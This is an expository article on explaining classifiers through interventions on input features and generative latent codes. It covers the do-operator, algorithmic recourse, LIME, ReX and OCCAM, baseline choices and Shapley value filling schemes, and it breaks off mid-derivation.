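# Causal explanation of classifiers by intervening on input features and on generative latent spaces

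## What it means to explain a classifier by intervening on its input

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications by risk of default, hospitals to sort scans, and photo software to sort pictures by what they show. Most modern classifiers have far too many parameters for anyone to find the reason for a decision by inspecting them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that change something about the input, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. Some of these methods change features that a person can name, such as a region of a photograph, a word in a sentence or a column in a table. Others change the latent code of a generative model, a second network that redraws the whole input. The vocabulary of both kinds, and the basis for calling them causal, come from the statistical study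 of cause and effect.

All these methods treat the classifier as a function f. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes the usual set-up, in which f takes a list of values x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number f(x), and the task is to say how far each xⱼ is responsible for that number. For example, the xⱼ can be the entries on a loan application or the pixel values of a photograph. A classifier with several classes returns a score for each, and the user chooses which score to explain, usually that of the highest-scoring class.

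A local explanation accounts for the output on one input, such as why a bank refused this applicant, rather than for how f behaves overall. Janzing and colleagues point out that the question makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should be instead. For example, a salary of $75,000 lowers a score only in comparison with some other salary, or with the average over many applicants.

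### Observing a value and setting it

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. The flame's height no longer depends on the gas, but it still affects how the meat cooks. The intervention therefore affects the meat but does not change the setting of the gas knob.

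Pearl (2009) defines interventions formally in *Causal inference in statistics*. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable it explains, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and of background factors the model leaves unexplained. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in this altered model, whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) describes Y in the original model, among the cases in which X happened to equal x.

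Observing a value and setting it can differ because an observed value is also evidence about other things. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses Pearl's example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. Finding that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about the rain, but switching it on for ten minutes is not.

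Observing an input's value and setting it to that value can give different average outputs. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each input is 0 or 1. The inputs have a hidden common cause, a fair coin that makes all three 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so the average output is 1.5. When we observe X₁ = 1, the coin must have come up heads, so the other inputs are also 1 and the output is 3. If we instead set X₁ to 1, the coin still determines X₂ and X₃, which are both 1 half the time and both 0 half the time, so the output averages 2. Observing X₁ = 1 is therefore associated with a rise of 1.5 above the average, while setting X₁ to 1 causes a rise of 0.5, and the difference of 1 comes from X₂ and X₃.

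Janzing and colleagues draw the same structure, with a common cause behind three inputs, and write the effect of the intervention as

E[f(X) | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃.

Replacing p(x₂, x₃) with p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) would give the observational quantity. The intervention removes the dependence between X₁ and the other two inputs but keeps the dependence between X₂ and X₃. This is why setting X₁ to 1 in the coin example gives an output of either 1 or 3, but never 2.

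### The real object and the numbers fed to the algorithm

In most sciences, it is hard to find out what an intervention would do. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion drawn from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. Only an experiment removes the need for such an assumption. Explaining why a classifier refused a loan might therefore seem to require a causal theory of salaries, savings and debts.

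Janzing and colleagues avoid this by separating two things that usually share a name: the true feature of the object, such as the applicant's salary, and the corresponding input to the algorithm, the number in the salary field. The two are normally equal because someone copies the first into the second. An intervention on the input breaks this link. An analyst can type $100,000 into the field while the applicant still earns $75,000. Nothing about the applicant changes, and f computes its output from the number in the field.

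For a question about the algorithm, the inputs cause the output by construction. It does not matter whether salary affects savings, whether both depend on education, or whether the property that the classifier predicts causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Janzing and colleagues say that the calculation requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output. Anyone who can run f can also do the experiment that is often unavailable in other settings, because they can set any input to any value as often as they like.

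Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes it as essentially varying the inputs to study their causal effect, and adds that people easily overlook the difference between the causal structure of a model and that of the thing it models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, is more reluctant to call attribution causal. It argues that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

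Much of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. If it means the salary that the applicant earns, the stricter view is right, because running f cannot show how a raise affects savings. If it means the number in the salary field, the origin of the data does not affect how f responds when that number changes and the others stay fixed. The data matter again when an analyst averages over values that the other fields might have taken. The coin example shows that such an average can be observational or interventional, and that the choice affects the answer.

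### Three questions about one refused loan

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's classifier is a fixed rule that approves a loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

| What changes | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance | Decision |
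|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refused |
| An analyst edits the balance field | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | Approved |
| An analyst edits the salary field | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | Approved |
| An analyst edits the salary field by less | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refused |
| The applicant gets a raise and saves 30% of it | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approved |

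Editing the fields shows what the classifier responds to. A dollar in the balance field counts five times as much as a dollar in the salary field, and either of the two larger edits reverses the decision. These are facts about f, and they would hold even if salaries and savings were unrelated in the world.

The last two rows of the table show why we need to ask separately what would happen if the applicant changed. The salary is $85,000 in both, but the bank approves only one. Karimi and colleagues assume that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. A real raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to savings. Here the do-operator changes the applicant's actual salary, and the savings equation determines the balance that goes on the form. The answer therefore depends on whether that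 equation is right. If the applicant spends the whole raise, the balance stays at $25,000 and the bank refuses again.

Neither answer identifies what causes the true label, which here is whether the applicant would repay. Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative and keeps it in the account until the bank decides. The balance really is $30,000 and the rule approves the loan, but the applicant is no better able to repay it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give a similar example, opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives causal definitions of gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement, which changes the true label for the better. Advice that relies on gaming also tends to stop working because, as Avasarala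 and colleagues note, gaming makes the classifier less accurate and the lender retrains it.

A feature's importance to a classifier can overstate or understate its causal effect on the outcome. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compares importance with causal effect on five small causal graphs, using a standard importance score based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit among features). In one graph, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. The predictor already has the second feature, so the first gets a low score, although manipulating it would change the outcome a great deal. In another graph, the feature is an effect of the outcome and scores high, although manipulating it would not change the outcome. In the loan case, a column recording calls from debt collectors would be such a feature, since the calls result from trouble with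 repayment and stopping them would not pay off the debt.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) gives the conditions under which the two kinds of effect coincide. It starts from the "model intervention effect", the change in a model's output when a feature goes from absent to present and all others stay constant. In general, this effect does not indicate real-world causality. Where the conditions hold, a specialist who already knows some of the direct causes can check whether the model depends on them.

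König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, observe that someone who wants to contest a decision needs the model's actual rationale, whereas someone who wants a better outcome needs to know about causal links outside the model. Their example is a hospital that admits visitors according to their predicted risk of Covid. Taking cough drops can change the prediction by suppressing a symptom, but it doesn't treat the infection. Recommending cough drops would therefore be useless to the visitor and could expose the ward to infection. Their effect on the prediction is still a correct account of the classifier, and someone auditing the hospital's system would want to know about it.

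### Generators, encoders and latent codes

Setting inputs to arbitrary values can produce combinations that could never occur. A classifier f will return a score for a loan applicant who is nineteen years old and has worked for thirty years, because it accepts any list of numbers of the right length. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the concern that breaking the dependence between features means evaluating a model on "impossible data points". The score is f's actual output for that input, but it may have little to do with how f treats the applicants it receives in practice.

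The problem is worse with images, because almost any crude edit produces a picture that no camera would record. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, note that the usual ways of removing part of an image, such as greying it out, blurring it or adding noise, often produce unrealistic images. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour might change its prediction drastically even if the sky had played no part in the original decision, because the edited picture is unlike any it was trained on. An analyst who relied on that change would wrongly conclude that the sky had mattered.

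One remedy is to make the changes with a model of what real inputs look like. A generator, G, turns a list of numbers, called the latent code z, into a realistic input. To produce a new input, one draws z at random from a simple distribution, typically a bell curve in each coordinate, and computes x = G(z). An encoder, E, finds a code for an existing input. The code is usually much shorter than the input, a few hundred numbers for a photograph with many thousands of pixels, so each number tends to affect many pixels at once.

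A variational autoencoder is built with both an encoder and a generator. It descends from the plain autoencoder, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an encoder network that compresses an input to a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from that code. In the variational version, the encoder returns a distribution of codes for each input, with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). During training, the decoder, which acts as the generator, receives a code z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is random noise. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, explains that one term of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and the other penalizes codes that are far from the simple distribution from which z will later be drawn. The two terms have to balance, because too much weight on the second can make the encoder return the same distribution for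 every input, so that the code carries little information about any of them. When the balance is right, the space of codes is smooth, and moving from one code to another usually gives a meaningful transition between the corresponding inputs, according to *Generative Models* (2026). The generated images are sometimes blurrier than those of other generators.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Training uses the discriminator's output to adjust the generator, and usually alternates between updating the two networks. The discriminator is not needed after training. The original design has no encoder, so to start from a particular photograph, one has to train an encoder separately or search for a code whose output resembles the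 photograph.

During a diffusion model's training, as Chen describes it, a fixed procedure adds noise to real images and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to remove some of it at each step. The noisy intermediate states can serve as latent variables, but they are as large as the image. Latent diffusion runs the same procedure on the short codes of an autoencoder, whose decoder then turns the final code into an image.

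With a generator G and an encoder E, the analyst can intervene on the latent code instead of the input. The analyst encodes the input as z = E(x), changes z to z′, decodes both and compares f(G(z′)) with f(G(z)). The comparison starts from G(z) rather than x because reconstruction is rarely perfect, and f may score the reconstruction differently from the original. Both decoded inputs look like real data, or at least like the generator's version of it. But G is trained on its own data, and *Discriminative Feature Attributions* warns that large generative models can contain biases and be hard to interpret. A change in the score may therefore reflect what the generator produced as well as what the classifier uses.

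## Removing and replacing parts of a single input

The simplest intervention on an input is to take something out, for example by covering the wheels in a photograph that the classifier labelled "bus". The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can name. In a text these are usually words. In an image they are often superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture.
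2. Choose a baseline value to put in place of a part. For an image this can be grey or black pixels, a blurred copy of the picture, or new content from an inpainting model, which fills a gap to match its surroundings. For a text, the analyst can simply delete the word.
3. Run the classifier f on versions of the input with different parts replaced, and record the score of the class in question.
4. Summarise the changes, either as a number for each part or as a set of parts that together account for the decision.

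A mask m records which parts of the input each version keeps. The entry mⱼ is 1 if part j has its original content and 0 if the baseline value replaces it, and xₘ is the resulting input. Replacing part j is the intervention do(mⱼ = 0).

### A worked example with two regions

Suppose a photograph has two regions, A and B, and f gives the class "dog" these scores:

| Region A | Region B | Score for "dog" |
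|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.9 |
| Present | Replaced | 0.8 |
| Replaced | Present | 0.3 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 0.3 |

Replacing only A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so A has a single-removal effect of 0.6. Replacing only B lowers it to 0.8, an effect of 0.1.

The last row of the table lets us summarize each part by its average effect instead. When B is missing, replacing A lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, an effect of 0.5. Averaging this with A's effect of 0.6 when B is present gives 0.55. When A is missing, replacing B changes nothing, so B's average effect is 0.05. Both summaries rank A far above B, but they differ because B adds to the score only when A is present.

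With d parts there are 2ᵈ possible masks. Fifty superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ of them, so methods for real images test only a sample.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a way to get a number for each part from such a sample. They called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME draws masks at random, runs f on each altered input, and then fits a simple model g that predicts the score from the mask alone. The explanation is the model g that minimises

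L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g predicts f for inputs close to x, and Ω penalises models too complex for a person to read. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, g is linear, with g(m) = w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d, and

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σₘ πₓ(xₘ) · (f(xₘ) − g(m))², with πₓ(xₘ) = exp(−D(x, xₘ)² / σ²).

D is the distance between the original input and the altered one, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The regression therefore gives more weight to lightly altered inputs than to heavily altered ones. The coefficient wⱼ is the importance of part j. Ω allows at most K non-zero coefficients, to keep the result readable. LIME first selects K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

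In the two-region example, a linear fit with a constant term and equal weight on all four masks gives coefficients of 0.55 and 0.05, equal to the averaged effects. If each replaced region instead divides a mask's weight by ten, the coefficients become about 0.59 and 0.09, close to the single-removal effects. The width σ thus determines how much masks that replace more than one region influence the fit, and two analysts who choose different widths can get different coefficients from the same classifier.

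The fit is also inexact. With equal weights, g predicts 0.875 for the intact picture, where f returns 0.9, because a weighted sum cannot express that B helps only when A is present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if f is highly non-linear even near x, and they suggest reporting the error of the fit along with the explanation. Their choice of parts also limits the explanation. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of present and absent superpixels can express that reason.

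*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds some uncertainty to LIME's explanations. The division into superpixels, which LIME takes from a separate program and never refines, adds more. If a superpixel contains part of a wheel and part of the road, LIME gives the road some of the credit for the prediction.

LIME can expose faults in a classifier that aren't apparent from its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

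They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning trusted this classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the superpixels LIME picked out, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the researchers had planted the fault, they could check LIME's explanations against it, which makes this better evidence than an explanation that merely looks sensible. However, the fault was easy for LIME because a single kind of region produced the prediction.

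### When either part is enough

Removing one part at a time fails when more than one part of the input is sufficient on its own for the decision. For example, a classifier might give "face" a score of 0.9 if at least one eye is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Covering either eye alone leaves the score at 0.9. An analyst who covered one region at a time would conclude that the eyes did not matter, although covering both would reverse the decision.

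Averaging over masks shows that the eyes matter but not how they combine. The left eye has an effect of 0 when the right eye is visible and 0.8 when it is not, which averages to 0.4. In a second classifier, which gives 0.9 only if both eyes are visible, the left eye has an effect of 0.8 when the right eye is visible and 0 when it is not, so the average is again 0.4. A linear fit with equal weights therefore gives both classifiers the same coefficients, even though covering one eye reverses the second classifier's decision and has no effect on the first.

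Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review, and checked what fraction of those words each explanation method recovered. A greedy method, which removed the most influential word, then the next, did much worse than LIME on the trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. LIME, which removes many words at once, recovered more than 90% of the words on average for both kinds of classifier.

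The literature on actual causality covers cases like the two eyes. Its subject is what makes one particular event the cause of another, rather than what tends to cause what in general. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set out a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which has three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Changing the cause must prevent the outcome, if necessary while some other variables are held at their actual values. No smaller part of the cause may meet the second condition. In the classifier that needs only one eye, neither eye meets the second condition alone, but the two together do. Each eye is therefore part of a cause, and Halpern calls any part of a cause a cause.

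### Minimal sets of pixels

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, apply this theory to images in a program called ReX. Their causal model has one variable per pixel for whether it is visible or masked, and one output variable for whether the classifier still returns the original class. They treat the pixels as causally independent. Covering a cat's ear does not alter the pixels that show its eye, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in photographs of real objects.

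ReX starts from a fully masked picture and searches for pixels that restore the original class when unmasked. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that the set produces the original class when every other pixel is masked, and no smaller set within it does. Kelly and Chockler also define a necessary explanation, which is a minimal set whose removal from the intact picture changes the class, and a complete explanation, which is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both.

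A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) applies the same rule to larger parts of an image. A part that suffices by itself has responsibility 1, and if five parts are needed together, each has responsibility 1/5.

These definitions separate the two face classifiers, as the table shows when each eye counts as one part:

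| | Either eye is enough | Both eyes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-removal effects | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Averaged effects | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Sufficient explanations | {left}; {right} | {left, right} |
| Necessary explanations | {left, right} | {left}; {right} |
| Complete explanation | {left, right} | {left, right} |
| Responsibility of each eye | 1 | 1/2 |

The responsibilities in the table follow the written definition, as do the worked examples in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. The paper's pseudocode instead gives a part responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be masked before masking that part changes the class. That formula would reverse the last row, giving each eye 1/2 when either is enough and 1 when both are needed.

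Finding exact explanations is not feasible for real pictures. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. ReX therefore approximates, first ranking the pixels and then building a set from the ranking:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles. Run the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest masked.
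2. Keep the combinations that still get the original class, and assign responsibility. If the smallest such combination has two rectangles, each gets 1/2.
3. Cut each responsible rectangle into four and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one intact while refining the other.
4. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels, or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
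5. Repeat the whole process from other random cuts, 20 times by default, and average the results to rank the pixels.
6. Starting from a fully masked picture, restore pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

The random cuts matter because a single partition can be uninformative. For example, an object in the exact centre may fall equally into all four rectangles. The refinement also means that ReX doesn't depend on fixed superpixels, as LIME does. In one example from Chockler and colleagues, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The ranking is crude after one round, but after many it has a peak on each side of the person, with the strongest around the rear tyre. The pixels of the rear tyre are enough for the classifier to output "bus", whereas the explanation around the front tyre also needs a small piece of the rear one.

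Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods by restoring pixels in the order each method ranked them until the network predicted the original class again. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet collection, this took an average of 3.3% of the picture with the ReX ranking and 6.5% with the LIME ranking. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the figures were 17% and 22%. The comparison favors ReX because ReX builds its ranking from the same kind of test used to score the methods. A smaller set of pixels is also not always easier to understand, and Kelly and Chockler say they do not claim that causal explanations are more interpretable than others.

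Some sufficient sets are also very weak evidence for the class. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph that ResNet50 labels "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of its pixels gets the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, similarly warns about low confidence. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a minimum confidence as a fraction of the original. For the wash basin picture, a complete explanation meeting such a threshold has a confidence of 0.757, higher than that of the whole picture, and masking the explanation's pixels changes the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to exactly 0.6, they had to restore pixels until 82% of the picture was visible. The pixels added at this stage lowered the confidence, even though the classifier labels them "wash basin"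 when they appear alone.

Restoring more of the original image can even change the class. ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" from a small set of its pixels, but when Kelly and Chockler added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The whole photograph is labelled "ladybug" again. A sufficient set therefore guarantees the class only on the masked background ReX used to test it, not on every partly restored version of the image.

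### How common redundancy is

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extended ReX to search for several explanations of the same decision. Each region had to reach at least 90% of the original confidence, and regions could not overlap. For ResNet50, 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet photographs (48%) had two or more sufficient regions. With no minimum confidence, the figure was 92%. In one photograph labelled "tennis racket", two of the regions include parts of the racket and a third shows only the player's shorts. The shorts got slightly higher confidence than either of the other regions. A method that stopped after one explanation could easily have returned part of the racket and missed the classifier's faulty use of the shorts.

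Earlier searches found less redundancy. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each picture into 49 square patches and searched for combinations that kept 90% of the original confidence. For VGGNet, an older network, their widest search found two or more non-overlapping combinations in about 18% of ImageNet pictures. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives about 30% when two combinations may share one patch. Coarse patches leave less room for separate explanations than individual pixels do, so part of the difference probably comes from the search rather than the classifier.

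Covering one region is also more likely to have no effect on some classifiers than on others, even when they are about equally accurate. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied the patch search to 13 networks. Older convolutional networks, and transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network, tended to behave like a logical "or", in that any of several small groups of patches was enough for a confident decision. Other transformers tended to combine evidence from more of the picture, and lost confidence gradually as patches were removed. For example, the search found an average of 12.6 sufficient groups of 5.5 patches for LeViT-256, which was trained to imitate a convolutional network, and 7.2 groups of 8.8 patches for Nest-T, which was not.

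Several explanations at once can be hard to take in, so Shitole and colleagues arranged them in a graph that shows how the confidence falls as each patch is removed. They tested it on 100 people, who chose which of two partly covered pictures would get the higher score. Participants with the graph were right significantly more often than those with an ordinary heat map.

### Removing whole objects

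Pixels and rectangles often have no natural name. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, remove things that people have words for, and use three other models to do so. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in the picture, such as "beak" or "feathers". SAM3, a segmentation model, finds the pixels that belong to each concept. LaMa, an inpainting model, then paints the concept out and fills the gap. The classifier scores the edited picture, and the contribution of concept k is

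s(x, k) = f(x) − f(x without k),

where f is the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals and no fixed list of concepts.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that, unlike OCCAM, reads the classifier's internal activations. They used Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, and tested both methods on the same 15,380 images for each classifier. For every concept a method proposed, they painted out the region and recorded the percentage by which the classifier's confidence in the predicted class fell.

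| Classifier | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop, CE-FAM | Largest drop, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

The average is over all concepts in an image, and the largest drop is for the single concept whose removal had the greatest effect. OCCAM also found at least one usable region in 99.6% of images, against 82.0% for CE-FAM. These results show that the regions OCCAM removes affect the classifiers' predictions. They are weaker evidence that it has found the right level of detail, because the scores do not adjust for the area removed, and removing the whole macaw is the surest way to lower a classifier's confidence in "macaw".

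OCCAM removes each concept on its own, so it would give each eye a contribution of zero in the classifier that needs only one. Removing whole objects reduces this problem when two sufficient regions lie on the same object, such as a bus, because painting out the bus removes both. But the problem remains when the redundant evidence belongs to different concepts, such as a beak and a patch of bright feathers.

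Russo and colleagues ranked concepts by their importance to each of several classifiers that match images to text labels, then removed the top three cumulatively, starting with the least important of them. The accuracy of one classifier, CLIP ViT-B/16, fell from 0.69 to 0.23, then to 0.11 and finally to 0.07. These results do not show whether the concepts are redundant, because each step removes a more important concept than the last, and some or all of the extra fall could come from that concept alone. Detecting redundancy would require finding images in which removing either of two concepts changes nothing but removing both changes the decision. With ten concepts, it is feasible to test all 45 pairs, but there are 1,023 combinations of one or more.

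The omission affects the conclusions people draw from small contributions. OCCAM also pools its measurements over many images, and a language model writes a summary for each class. The summary for a class of parrots lists large drops for "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" and very small ones for "beak" and "eye", and suggests that the classifier does not rely mainly on the beak and the eye. Small drops do not establish this, because the classifier may be able to recognise a parrot well from its beak, and removing the beak may cause only a small drop because the rest of the bird is still there.

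### What to put in the gap

Every result so far depends on the baseline value. The wolf and husky classifier predicts "wolf" when the bottom of the picture contains snow or any other light background. If an analyst replaces the snow with dark grey, the prediction should change, and the snow will appear important. If the analyst blurs the snow instead, the bottom of the picture stays light, so the prediction should stay the same and the snow will appear irrelevant. Both experiments are sound, but the first tests the effect of removing brightness and texture together, while the second tests the effect of removing only texture.

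Masking with a uniform colour also has no effect where the picture already has that colour. For instance, black pixels cannot remove a black cat's fur, so the fur may get no credit for the label "cat". In the extreme case, a classifier gives a completely masked picture the same class as the original, so the minimal sufficient set is empty by definition.

Patches of plain colour can add evidence as well as remove it, because the classifier may respond to their straight edges and corners. Shitole and colleagues give this as the reason many methods use a blurred copy of the picture, and they also round the corners of their patches. However, blurring leaves some information behind, as in the snow example.

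Removing words or table columns raises similar difficulties. A classifier that only counts words can handle a text with one word missing, but one that processes whole sentences may receive an ungrammatical sentence or one with a new meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" turns a complaint into praise. A column in loan application data usually cannot be left blank, so the analyst has to pick a value for it or average the classifier's output over many values.

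*3D ReX* (2025) says that what makes a replacement meaningful is debatable and often depends on the dataset, the task and the classifier. It cites a finding that ReX, with zero as the baseline value, gave explanations that matched human outlines of brain tumours well on MRI slices. This is encouraging, but the match would be misleading if the classifier were relying on something else.

One response is to require an explanation to hold for more than one baseline. Kelly and Chockler replace the single masking value with a function that can assign a different value to each pixel or take the values from another photograph. They define a multi-context explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original class under every masking function in a chosen collection. A larger collection makes the result depend less on any one masking function, but the explanation will probably need more pixels.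 In their experiments, the masking function sets every masked pixel to zero.

Inpainting offers a more realistic alternative. To check whether the edits had introduced visible faults, Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited pictures using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the distance between two collections of images in a neural network's feature space. The distances were very small, 0.76 for the Broden dataset and 1.20 for ImageNet-S. But because the measure compares whole collections, it cannot show that a particular edit is free of faults or that the new content is neutral between the classes.

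An inpainting model is a generative model, so when it fills the place where a beak was, it may paint feathers, foliage or another beak, and the classifier's score will differ in each case. The measured drop is therefore the effect of replacing the beak with something likely under the inpainting model. An analyst who fills the gap with grey pixels at least knows exactly what replaced the beak. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to explaining one black box with another, and build altered medical scans from pixel values in ReX explanations instead of using a generator.

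## Choosing values for the features that are not being tested

Replacing part of an image with inpainted content instead of grey pixels makes the replacement fit its surroundings. Tabular data involves the same choice. To find out what an applicant's salary contributes to a score, an analyst can replace the other values with ones chosen independently of the salary or with ones that usually go with it. This can determine whether a column that the classifier never uses gets credit for the output. Most of the debate about this choice concerns Shapley values.

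### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a classifier, we treat the features as the team. Let v(S) be the output we should expect from f when only the features in the set S have their values from the input. Features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. This change can depend on which features joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

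φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum is over every set S that excludes feature j. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

In the photograph with two regions, the Shapley values are the same as the averaged effects, 0.55 for A and 0.05 for B. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores of the intact picture and the fully masked one, here 0.6. With three or more features, they are no longer plain averages over masks, because the formula gives more weight to very small and very large sets. KernelSHAP, a widely used program, estimates Shapley values with a regression on sampled masks, like LIME's, but its weights depend only on how many features each mask keeps.

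### Three ways to fill in the rest

A classifier needs a complete input, so computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. Here x_S denotes the values kept from the input, and X_R denotes the remaining features.

- **Marginal filling** draws the remaining features from the data as a whole, whatever the kept values are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
- **Conditional filling** draws them from cases that share the kept values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
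- **Causal filling** draws them from the distribution that would result if someone gave the real attributes in S these values: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Suppose the analyst holds an applicant's salary at $75,000. Marginal filling combines it with the bank balances of all applicants, including the very rich and the very poor. Conditional filling uses only the balances of applicants who earn $75,000. Causal filling uses the balances that applicants would have if their salaries became $75,000, which depends on how much salary affects savings.

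Many papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold", where the data manifold is the part of the input space that contains real inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the choice of v is often the most important choice in the calculation, and marginal and conditional filling agree in general only when the features are independent.

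### Two features that always agree

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the classifier f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both features are 0 or 1, they are equal in every real case, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), f returns 1, which is 1/2 more than its average output. This 1/2 is the amount to be divided between the two features.

Three of the four values are the same under every filling. With no features kept, v(∅) = 1/2. With x₁ kept, f returns 1 whatever x₂ is, so v({1}) = 1. With both kept, v({1, 2}) = 1. Only v({2}), the output we should expect when x₂ is 1 and x₁ has to be filled in, depends on the filling.

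Under conditional filling, x₁ must also be 1, because the two are always equal. So v({2}) = 1, and the unused feature gets

φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼.

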